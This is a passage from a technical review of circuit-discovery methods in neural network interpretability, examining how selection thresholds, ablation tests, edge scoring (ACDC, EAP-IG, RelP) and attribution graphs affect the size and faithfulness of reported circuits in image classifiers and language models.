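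The team doesn't report a keep-only test. In the closest experiment, adding back connections in ResNet-50's last block in order of their sensitivity scores improved the output, and removing them in the same order made it worse. This suggests that the scores rank connections sensibly within that block, though Rajaram and colleagues' method produced slightly steeper curves. The experiment doesn't show whether a circuit that runs through many layers can produce the prediction alone.

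### What happened when the threshold was looser

The supplement to *Granular Concept Circuits* repeats the ResNet-50 test with sensitivity thresholds at the 95th, 90th, 80th, 70th and 60th percentiles. The researchers expected looser thresholds to admit more neurons and so produce a larger logit drop. They describe this as "attenuating" the circuits, but the intervention was evidently full ablation, since the results at the 95th percentile are identical to those in the main test.

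| Percentile | Intact logit | Random neurons removed | Outside neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| 90 | 16.77 | 15.15 | 15.41 |
| 80 | 17.28 | 15.61 | 16.12 |
| 70 | 16.71 | 14.81 | 15.15 |
| 60 | 16.52 | 14.54 | 15.43 |

The supplement gives only four logits for the circuits themselves across the five thresholds: 6.41, 6.60, 10.42 and 6.92. The 6.41 belongs to the 95th percentile because it matches the main test. The thresholds for the other three depend on which logit is missing. If the 60th percentile's logit is missing, the logit drops for the 95th through 70th percentiles are 10.76, 10.17, 6.86 and 9.79, in that order.

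Wherever the gap is, three of the drops are between 9.6 and 10.8, while the logit of 10.42 means a drop of 6.3 to 6.9, at least a third smaller than the drop at the 95th percentile. Kwon and colleagues call the drop "largely consistent" across thresholds, which is fair for three of the four values but not for the fourth, 10.42.

The reported average drop of 5.66 can't be right either. The four available drops average about 9.4. For all five to average 5.66, the missing logit would have to be about 25.8, which would mean that removing the circuits raised the logit by about 9.

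The intact logit also varies between thresholds, from 16.52 to 17.28. The threshold doesn't affect the intact network, so the team probably used different images for each threshold. Without error bars, it is hard to tell how much this affected the drops. The intact logits differ by less than 0.8, while the circuit result of 10.42 is at least 3.5 higher than the others. That gap could reflect a real difference between the circuits, an unusual set of images or a misprint.

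### How much did the circuits grow?

The researchers say that a looser threshold captures more neurons, but they don't report how many neurons the circuits contained at any threshold. Without those numbers, a logit drop that stays flat across thresholds is hard to interpret. It would be much more surprising if the circuit had grown eightfold than if it had grown by a tenth.

The circuits do appear to have grown. Removing as many random neurons as each circuit contained caused a steadily larger logit drop, from 1.51 at the 95th percentile to 1.62, 1.67, 1.90 and then 1.98 at the 60th. If the drop is roughly proportional to the number of neurons removed, the circuits grew by only about a third, but the drop may not increase so evenly.

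The researchers don't make clear which setting of the peak-over-threshold method they changed, and the expected growth of the circuits depends on it. If the percentile was the final cut-off, moving it from the 95th to the 60th would let 40% of the next layer's neurons pass the sensitivity threshold instead of 5%. The Semantic Flow Score would then remove some of them. Because every accepted neuron can lead to others, the circuits could become much larger.

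If the percentile was only the starting level for fitting the curve, changing it might barely move the final cut-off. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the cut-off is set so that only 1 score in 1,000 exceeds it. The fitted curve places the cut-off 3.9 above the 95th percentile, which is 3.0, or 6.0 above the 60th percentile, which is 0.9, so it comes to 6.9 either way. Real scores wouldn't fit the curve perfectly, so the cut-off would shift somewhat, but the circuits might not change much.

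### The redundancy hypothesis

To explain the result, Kwon and colleagues suggest that only a small part of the network is actively involved in processing a given picture, and the rest is redundant. A strict threshold would then already capture the important neurons, and a looser one would mostly add neurons that make no difference.

"Redundant" could mean that these neurons contribute nothing, or that they carry signals other neurons also carry. The logit drop can't distinguish between these possibilities, and a flat result could also have other causes. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis and don't test it separately.

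The paper's results make it unlikely that the neurons outside the circuits contribute nothing. Removing a sample of them lowered the logit by 1.05 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and by 1.09 with it at the 60th. If these drops reflect lost information about the picture, even the largest circuits left out neurons that contributed to the prediction. The results better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which some neurons matter much more than others and the strict threshold already finds many of the important ones.

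The recommendation to use a percentile between 90 and 95 doesn't depend on this explanation, because looser thresholds take more computing time and didn't increase the logit drop in these results. But Kwon and colleagues warn that a strict threshold can split one concept across several circuits, so a researcher who wants to trace a whole concept might prefer a looser one.

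## Why a looser threshold can add components without a larger logit drop

Suppose a strict selection threshold gives a circuit C, and a looser one adds a further set of components, A. Kwon and colleagues found that removing C and A together usually lowered the logit about as much as removing C alone. If drop(S) is the logit drop from removing a set S, their sweep measures

drop(C and A) − drop(C)

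This is the effect of removing A from a network that has already lost C, and it can be zero even when the intact network depends on A. A flat curve therefore has several possible explanations besides the proposed one, that most of the network is redundant.

### A flat sweep worked by hand

Consider a network of six components, with zero as the reference value. On one picture, s outputs 4, and t reads only s and passes on the same number. Two others, v and w, each output 2, while r outputs 4 and i outputs 0. The logit is

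2t + w − v + i + r = 8 + 2 − 2 + 0 + 4 = 12

Each row of the table loosens the threshold a little further.

| Circuit | Logit drop from knocking it out | Drop from removing only the additions | Logit from keeping only the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 8 | | 0 |
| s, t | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| s, t, i | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| s, t, i, v, w | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| All six | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The logit drop stays at 8 while the circuit grows from one component to five. Component t carries the whole signal from s to the logit, and removing t alone lowers the logit by 8. Component r supplies a third of the logit but enters the circuit only in the last row. Someone who saw only the logit-drop column might wrongly conclude that the network needs little besides s.

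### Idle components and silenced ones

Component i fits the redundancy hypothesis best, because removing only i from the intact network changes nothing, and neither does adding it to the circuit in the keep-only test. If newly added components show both results, the prediction probably doesn't need them, at least with that reference value.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran their search method, ACDC, on two tiny transformers whose programs they knew in advance. When they replaced activations with zeros, ACDC recovered the correct circuit at any threshold above zero, presumably because the other edges contributed nothing. It did poorly on the same networks when they used activations copied from other inputs instead.

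In the knock-out column, t looks as superfluous as i, because t has no signal to pass on once s is removed. The experimenter can tell them apart by removing s and measuring t's activation, which falls from 4 to 0, or by removing only t and measuring the logit, which falls by 8.

Silencing is a strong candidate explanation for the concept circuits in image classifiers. The search works forward from the same root neurons at every sensitivity threshold, so each neuron added by a looser threshold is downstream of at least one other neuron that the experiment also removes. How far this silences the added neurons is unknown, because the sensitivity score measures a neuron's share of its layer's total fall in activation, not the fraction of its own activation that it loses. A neuron whose activation falls only from 10 to 9 can score highly if activations in the rest of its layer barely fall.

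If A contains a copy of a signal in C, the copy still works after C is removed, so removing the copy too makes the logit drop larger. If "redundant" means "duplicated", the redundancy hypothesis would therefore often predict a rising curve. A flat curve is evidence against such copies in A, unless another copy or a backup component outside both sets compensates for the removal.

### When the logit has little left to lose

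Although logits have no lower bound in general, a prediction has limited support, so removing more components may not lower its logit further. Suppose the logit is 6a + 3b − 5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a and b both output 1. The intact logit is 4. Removing a lowers it to 0, and removing b as well leaves it at 0, so b appears to contribute nothing, even though removing b alone lowers the logit by 3.

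Attenuating in steps reveals the difference. Weakening a by a quarter lowers the logit by 1.5, and weakening both by a quarter lowers it by 2.25. The two curves separate early and meet again once the logit reaches 0. A gap at partial strength rules out idle additions, which would leave the two curves identical throughout, but it doesn't prove that there is a floor. In the six-component network, halving s lowers the logit by 4, while halving s and then halving what t passes on lowers it by 6, although full removal lowers it by 8 either way.

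An experimenter can find the floor by removing every component and recording the logit. Kwon and colleagues' sweep doesn't list this value, so it is hard to say whether the logit of about 6.5 that remained at most thresholds was close to the floor.

Accuracy has a more obvious floor. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each of their five Pythia models, and knocking out the resulting circuit reduced accuracy on the copying task to 0% every time. Knocking out a larger circuit couldn't have reduced it further, so this test couldn't show whether additional edges mattered.

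The floor isn't always the lowest point on the curve. Shi and colleagues tested two circuits in GPT-2 small, the Mary-and-John circuit and one for naming a year later than a given one. When they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. Removing more random edges also didn't bring the effect closer to the circuit's. When they used zeros instead, larger random sets did steadily more damage by comparison. So the same removals can produce a flat or sloping curve, depending on the replacement.

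### Additions that cancel, circuits that barely grow, and noise

In the six-component network, v and w enter the circuit together and their effects cancel: removing w lowers the logit by 2, and removing v raises it by 2. Removing them as a group would hide this, so the experimenter has to remove them one at a time and record the sign of each change. In the keep-only test, a circuit with w but not v produces too high a logit, and adding v brings it back down.

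In practice, components that oppose the prediction tend to enter the circuit only once the threshold is loose. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed the attention heads that work against the right name in the Mary-and-John task, except at very small thresholds, which admit the most edges. In image classifiers, circuits from one photograph can support different labels, as the schipperke example showed, so a looser threshold may also admit neurons that favour a rival label.

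A looser threshold may also add hardly any neurons. Kwon and colleagues' method includes a neuron only if it passes both the sensitivity threshold and a separate filter for shared top pictures. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer pass a strict sensitivity threshold and 400 pass a loose one. If half of each group also passes the filter, the circuit grows eightfold, from 25 neurons to 200. But if 45 of the first 50 pass the filter and only 10 of the other 350 do, the circuit grows from 45 to 55. So the filter can hold the circuit's size steady only if weakly sensitive neurons also tend to fail it. Reporting the circuit's size at each threshold would show whether it stays steady, without any new intervention.

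If the circuit did grow, the experimenter still needs to check whether the added components matter more than randomly chosen ones would. As a control, they can add the same number of random outside components to the strict circuit and remove the enlarged set. If the random additions increase the logit drop and the selected ones don't, the selected ones are more likely to be silenced or opposed than the average component is to be idle.

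Finally, a curve can look flat because the measurement is too noisy to show a slope. Suppose the logit drop varies between images with a standard deviation of 4, and the experimenter tests each threshold on a different set of 100 images. The standard error of each average is 4/√100 = 0.4, and that of the difference between two averages is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. A true change smaller than about 1.1, or two standard errors, could then be hard to distinguish from noise. If the experimenter uses the same images throughout, the standard error depends on how much the change itself varies between images. If that change has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1 and the limit falls to about 0.2.

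### What a flat curve says about the rest of the network

The added components are unneeded only if they are idle. Silenced components carry the signal in the intact network, and opposing ones help set the logit's value. A floor, a circuit that didn't grow, or a noisy measurement leaves open whether the additions are needed. Even finding that they are idle would not show whether components that never entered the circuit, such as r, are needed.

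A flat stretch can also end abruptly. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number written in another base, such as 255 in base 16. The prompt gives the number, the base and the digit's position. They then blocked the attention that carries the requested position to the answer, one layer after another, and measured average accuracy.

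| Layers blocked (numbered 0 to 9) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| All | 32.06% |

Starting from the deepest layer, the curve is almost flat for the first six of the ten layers, but it drops 56 points when layer 1 is added later. Stopping after those six layers would have suggested that the answer hardly depends on this information.

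The order in which layers are blocked also matters. With layers 0 to 2 blocked, blocking the remaining seven causes a further drop of 24 points. With layers 0 and 1 intact, blocking layer 2 and those same seven causes a drop of only 9. The later layers therefore seem nearly useless or fairly important depending on which other layers are blocked.

### How ACDC sets a threshold

In language models, researchers have several ways of turning a threshold into a circuit, and they don't all control the same thing. ACDC's threshold, τ, applies to one edge at a time:

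1. Start with the full graph and work from the output back towards the input.
2. At each component, temporarily remove one incoming edge by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted input.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph.
4. If the removal raised the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
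5. Repeat for every edge.

A smaller τ is looser because it keeps more edges. Conmy and colleagues plotted divergence against the number of edges for many values of τ. A circuit is among the best if no other circuit is both smaller and closer to the full model. On the task of naming a later year, one ACDC run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

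Since every removal can add almost τ to the divergence, the rule guarantees only that

total divergence < τ × number of edges removed

This is a very weak guarantee. For Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a τ of about 0.0006 and removed about 78,000 edges, so the guarantee only limits the divergence to almost 50. The measured divergence was 0.50, far below that limit but still about 800 times τ. In the other four models, it was between 150 and 1,200 times τ. A small threshold for each edge therefore doesn't ensure a faithful circuit, and the experimenter also has to test the whole circuit.

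If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC can remove the first without affecting the output but then has to keep the second, so the order of testing decides which one ends up in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of τ between 0.01 and 0.000001. Moving one value up or down from their choice changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. But the performance of circuits found with words of one frequency and tested on words of another changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

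This flat result is more informative than the one from image classifiers because the researchers reported how much the circuits grew and tested them with only the selected edges kept. It suggests that many of the added edges contribute little to the copying task when the rest of the circuit is present. It can't rule out that the model has other ways to do the task.

### A 20% rule in GPT-2

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, applied a threshold to whole components. They compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers and learned to imitate GPT-2's outputs. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They measured the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt.

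The researchers went through the layers backwards and then forwards, replacing each head or MLP with its average on corrupted prompts. They kept a component if removing it cost at least 20% of the original logit difference. Keeping only the resulting circuit lowered the logit difference by 18.99% in GPT-2 and 19.88% in DistilGPT2. Knocking the circuit out took it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT2, so both models then slightly preferred the wrong number. (Haskins and Adams call the keep-only result "completeness" and the knock-out result "faithfulness", the reverse of the usual terms.)

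They also repeated the search with thresholds from 10% to 30%. The circuits contained 10 or 11 MLPs. DistilGPT2 has only six, so this sweep must have used GPT-2.

| Loss needed to keep a component | Logit difference from the circuit alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| 15% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| 25% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| 30% | 70.7% | 29.3% |

The loss is just below the threshold in every row, as expected if the search keeps removing components until the total loss would pass a limit. The keep-only score of about 80% therefore mostly follows from the choice of a 20% threshold, and is weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

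At every threshold, the circuit had 28 to 30 of GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs, and knocking it out left about 4% of the logit difference. Haskins and Adams conclude that the circuit captures the same core mechanism at every threshold. Its steady size makes this plausible. The steady knock-out result adds little evidence, because the circuit barely grew and knocking it out at the strictest threshold already removed nearly all of the logit difference. The keep-only score changed by 21 points across thresholds, so adding or substituting a few components made a difference that the knock-out test didn't detect.

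The 20% can't be each component's separate contribution, since 28 such contributions would add up to 560%. Components in a chain can each block the same signal, as s and t do in the worked example. Components that matter little in the intact model can also become essential after the search removes the alternatives.

### Testing a circuit for unnecessary edges

A minimality test approaches the curve from the other side, by asking what a circuit can lose. Shi and colleagues' test for unnecessary edges, from 2024, measures the effect of removing an edge e from a circuit C as

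δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

over many inputs, with everything outside the circuit already ablated. An edge counted as unnecessary if there was good statistical evidence that its effect did not exceed those of at least 90% of the edges from their random baseline paths. For each of the two GPT-2 small circuits, they drew 10,000 random edges, and they corrected for testing many edges at once.

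They then removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. Only the Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for naming a later year could lose 20% of their edges with little effect, and the latter could lose about half. This is good evidence that these published circuits contained superfluous edges, but it doesn't show how much of the whole model is superfluous, because the rest of the model was missing throughout the test.

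In the Mary-and-John circuit, the match to the full model didn't worsen steadily as edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues link to heads that make the right answer less likely. The Python documentation circuit passed the minimality test even though it could lose a few edges without harm. Random edges in the small model containing that circuit had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to count as necessary.

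If two edges are copies of each other, testing edges one at a time would wrongly mark both as unnecessary. Removing edges cumulatively avoids this, because once the first copy is gone, removing the second harms the prediction.

### When the first 50 components add nothing

The keep-only test can produce flat curves too. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads a table of numbers and writes a formula to fit them. They asked which components of its encoder, the part that reads the numbers, lead it to write "sin".

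In one method, the researchers removed each component separately and ranked the components by how much the logit changed. They then replaced every component with its average and restored them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of its components back before it performed well enough.

Those 50 components may still be needed. The flat stretch probably occurred because the highest-ranked components lacked partners they depend on, just as one input to an AND gate can't turn it on without the other. When van Breda and Acar searched over whole sets of components, they found a circuit of 57, about half the encoder, that kept "sin" among the model's top three choices on every test formula, as the full model did. Knocking it out removed "sin" from the top three every time. So about as many components can be enough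 if the search selects them as a group.

The search method also affected how many components a given performance target seemed to require. For the logarithm, the group search found a circuit of 50 components, while removing components one at a time left 87. The larger circuit also failed the researchers' accuracy requirement on new formulas. For "sin", though, the one-at-a-time method found a circuit one component smaller than the group search did.

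van Breda and Acar describe the cut-off they applied to the ranked list as "inherently arbitrary" and warn that another could give a very different size. Their circuits contain 40–78% of the components they searched, much more than the small percentages common in language-model work. They suggest that a vocabulary of only about 20 symbols forces the model to spread its computation more widely.

### Choosing and reporting a threshold

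The performance of the whole circuit is a better basis for choosing its size than a threshold for single components or edges, though such a threshold is convenient for the search. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used whole-circuit performance to choose the size of circuits that detect mistakes in simple sums. It ranked edges by their estimated effect and took the smallest number that gave a faithfulness score between 99% and 101%. The upper limit rejects circuits that score too high because they leave out opposing parts. In four small language models, 100 to 900 edges were enough, less than 0.1% of the total.

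They then looked for a circuit that would work for eight different wordings of the problem by keeping edges that appeared in at least a set number of the eight separate circuits. For one type of mistake in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 53 edges common to all eight already scored close to 100%, so including edges found in fewer circuits could barely raise the score. But a subset of 49 of those edges scored only 82.5%. This sharp drop below 53 edges, with little to gain above it, is a good reason to choose 53, and reporting only the score at 53 would not have shown it.

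The inputs used to choose a threshold should be separate from those used to judge the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose τ on a mixed set of words and then applied it unchanged to each frequency group, so differences between the groups' circuits couldn't come from separate tuning. Such sweeps take a lot of compute, and the study's full set of searches took about 736 GPU hours.

A useful report gives the circuit's size and the results of both tests at every threshold, on the same inputs and with error bars. It also gives the output with nothing removed and with everything removed, and the results for random sets of the same sizes. Researchers should check whether the circuits at different thresholds contain the same parts, since circuits with equal scores can differ. Darade and Thorat checked this for a separate circuit search in their digit-reporting models, with nine threshold settings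 in each of three networks. On average, the routes between token positions overlapped by 93% with those in their main circuit, and 21 of the 27 searches recovered all 17 of its routes.

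## Small circuits in language models

How well a threshold or an edge budget works depends on the scores that rank the edges. ACDC scores an edge by removing it and running the model again, which takes about five hours for a single sentence in GPT-2 Large. Most recent searches in language models instead estimate the effects of all the edges at once.

### Scoring every edge at once

The usual method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It needs an original prompt and a corrupted version of it. An edge's score estimates how much the output measure would fall if that edge carried its signal from the corrupted prompt:

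score = (e − e′) × average slope of the output measure with respect to the edge's signal

Here e is the edge's signal on the original prompt and e′ is its signal on the corrupted one. (Real signals are lists of numbers, so the method multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results.) To average the slope, the method moves the whole input from the corrupted prompt to the original in m equal steps:

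input at step k = z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

z and z′ are the lists of numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens. At each step, a single backward pass gives the slopes for every edge, so the cost depends on the number of steps and not on the number of edges.

Suppose an edge carries 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the original, and the slopes at four steps are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.1. The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a score of 0.8. The slope at the original prompt alone would give only 0.2, because the output has almost levelled off there.

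The experimenter then keeps the N highest-scoring edges. Wu and Barez report that this kind of scoring takes less than ten seconds on the sentence that took ACDC five hours. They also point out that an edge carrying irrelevant information can still have a nonzero slope, and that scoring edges separately ignores how they work in combination. Taking more steps fixes neither problem, and on exam questions even 1,000 steps brought no improvement.

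### Why the usual score fails on single questions

Wu and Barez wanted to explain how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, answers individual MMLU questions. Their corrupted version of each prompt kept the four options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The ordinary faithfulness score divides by the difference between the model's outputs on the original and corrupted versions. That difference is usually large and positive over a whole task, but on a single question it can be tiny, or negative if the model does better without seeing the question.

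The table shows three marketing questions. The output measure is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Model, original question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the circuit misses the model's output by 0.14, which looks very large only because the two versions differ by 0.12. In the second row, the circuit's output is lower than the model's, even though a score of 1.32 suggests that it overshoots. The sign flips because the model favoured the right option more strongly when the question was missing. Averaging over all 152 astronomy questions didn't remove these problems, and the mean score still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew.

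The last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose, called Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

As before, m(M) is the intact model's output, m(C) is the circuit's, and m(∅) is the output when every edge carries its corrupted signal. NDF is 1 if m(C) equals m(M), and 0 if m(C) is at least as far from m(M) as m(∅) is.

Ordinary scores of 0.6 and 1.4 both become an NDF of 0.6, so a circuit gains nothing by leaving out parts that oppose the answer. The drawback is that a bad circuit and a terrible one can get the same NDF. NDF is also still very strict on questions like the first, where a miss of 0.12 is enough to bring the score to zero.

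### Choosing the best of ten circuits

While testing the standard method on single sentences, Wu and Barez noticed that edge scores from a reworded sentence sometimes gave a much better circuit for the original than the original's own scores did. They turned this into a search method, best-of-N sampling:

1. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge ten times, once on the original and once on each paraphrase.
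3. Each set of scores produces one circuit of the chosen size.
4. All ten circuits run on the original question, and the one with the highest NDF wins.

The reasoning is that the scores only roughly separate important edges from trivial ones. Whether a small circuit works can depend on a few edges with scores near the cut-off, and rewording the question changes how those edges rank.

Across nine MMLU subjects, the winning circuits reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges, or 1.3%. The standard method, which builds circuits from the original question's scores alone, needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same NDF. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, winning circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, reached an NDF of about 0.4. The standard method couldn't match that with 300,000 edges.

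Averaging the ten sets of scores worked no better than using one. This counts slightly against the idea that noise is the main problem, since averaging should reduce noise. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may also dilute edges that matter only for the original wording. Either way, most of the 51.7% was due to a poor search.

### How much the 1.3% shows

An NDF of 0.6 is partial recovery. An average of 0.6 could mean, for example, that the typical circuit achieves about 60% of full recovery, or that 60% of the circuits recover fully and the rest recover nothing.

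The baseline for these scores is also above zero. On MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, circuits made of random edges score 0.1 to 0.2, and so do the complements of the selected circuits. The measure compares only the answer options, and the model spreads its logits across them whether or not it is given the question. As a result, on a few questions even a bad circuit's output differs from the model's by less than the difference between the two versions. Relative to that baseline, a score of 0.6 is a little over halfway to a perfect match.

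A more serious worry is that the method selects each circuit by the score it then reports. If ten circuits had scores spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5 but the best would average 0.91. Wu and Barez ran a useful control for this on the astronomy questions, taking the best of ten random circuits. It stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so picking a lucky winner from random edges can't explain 0.6 at 5,000. (Between about 50,000 and 200,000 edges, the best random circuit actually beat the standard method, which says something about how poor the standard scores are on such questions.)

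The control only partly removes the problem, because circuits built from paraphrases probably vary more in quality than random ones and so gain more from the selection. Each circuit also has to match only one number, the right option's logit minus the average logit of the wrong options, so it could still rank the wrong options differently from the model.

Finding a small circuit that comes close to the model's output on a question is enough to show that such a circuit exists, however many candidates the search tried. But if the claim is that the model used this circuit to answer, the circuit should also pass a test that wasn't used to select it.

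Wu and Barez ran one such test in GPT-2 small. They took sentences such as "The doctor said that", after which the model strongly prefers one gender for the next word. For 32 sentences, they took the best and the worst of ten circuits, used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in each, and set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst, so the features found in higher-scoring circuits had more influence. But the model's preference was typically more than 3 logits to begin with, so most of it remained.

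The 5,000 edges also have a narrower task because the corrupted question keeps all four options. They have to supply only the question's influence on the choice, not the options' text or the answer format.

### Circuits made of individual neurons

A circuit of edges between whole attention heads and MLPs shows where information goes but reveals little about what it is. Sparse-autoencoder features are easier to label, and many researchers assumed that they also gave smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption and found that about 200 neurons were nearly enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

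With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits of the same quality. Scoring neurons with RelP instead closed the gap. RelP multiplies a neuron's change in activation between the two prompts by the slope of the output, measured in a linearised copy of the network. This copy fixes the divisors in the normalisation layers, the attention patterns, and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values on the current prompt.

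Freezing helps with SiLU, the function in Llama's neurons, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. For an input of 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope at that point is 1.09, so slope times input gives 2.18, more than the actual output. With σ frozen at 0.88, slope times input gives exactly 1.76. RelP also halves the slope wherever the network multiplies two signals, since the scores would otherwise count the whole product once for each signal. With these rules, the scores in each layer add up to the same total, and computing them takes one backward pass instead of the ten that integrated gradients took.

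Arora and colleagues found the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others, replacing removed neurons with their average value. They ran the tests on the original network, not the linearised copy. The feature circuits had an advantage because they could include an "error" node containing whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but neuron circuits of the same size did as well.

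This is good evidence that small circuits don't require a second, specially trained network. But the figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, with the attention heads left running, and leaves out the connections between neurons. The team ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 of them, far too many for anyone to read, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

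The researchers found the 257-neuron circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas by keeping neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, then picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals.

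A factor of −4 reverses a signal and quadruples it, so these results show what the neurons can do more than how much the answer depends on them. A test on one "say a capital" neuron used only factors between 0 and 2. Adjusting that neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions of this kind.

### Attribution graphs

The six groups match ones that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with attribution graphs, the best-known way of drawing a circuit for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the running sum at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the real MLP outputs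 while keeping few features active.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's about half the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easy ones.

Matching the original model's output half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version of the transcoder model for each prompt. They add the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's back in as fixed "error nodes", and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because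 the error nodes would guarantee it even with a useless transcoder.

With so much frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Those contributions are the edges of the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions, so the researchers prune by influence:

1. Drop the signs of the edge weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.
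2. Multiply the weights along each path from a node to the output.
3. Add up the results for all such paths. The total is the node's influence.
4. Keep the most influential nodes until they cover about 80% of the total influence, then do the same for edges, up to about 98%.

If A is the matrix of scaled weights, one formula covers all paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output receives +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. Dividing each absolute value by their sum gives F a weight of 0.75 and G a weight of 0.25. If F receives 4 from feature H and 1 from an error node, H has an influence of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 on the output and the error node has 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Because the weights use absolute values, G counts even though it works against the answer. Pruning by influence is therefore less likely to discard opposing features than a method that keeps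 only features that support the answer.

### What pruning a graph costs

The default settings typically keep about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The table shows how the results for one prompt, which asked for an acronym, changed as the researchers varied the share of influence to keep.

| Influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
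| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

"Completeness" here is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on influential nodes. It is unrelated to the knock-out test. Error nodes and pruned nodes count as unexplained. Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers completeness by 17 points. No threshold stands out as the natural one, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary.

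A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt's tokens. One example graph had a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. Both scores are calculated from the graph, without running the model with everything else removed, so a 55-node graph has not been shown to pass a keep-only test.

The researchers checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence the graphs assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the activations, the corrected version predicted the direction of the change one layer later fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The errors grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore a decent source of hypotheses about short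 steps but are less reliable for long chains.

Some of a graph's small size comes from the method used to build it. In one example, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Merging is convenient if the chain only passes one signal along, but it hides any computation the model does between those layers.

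Freezing attention can leave the most interesting step out of the graph. When the model picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to features that respond to text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information acts through the attention patterns. Wu and Barez include edges into each head's queries and keys, so their circuits can at least contain this step.

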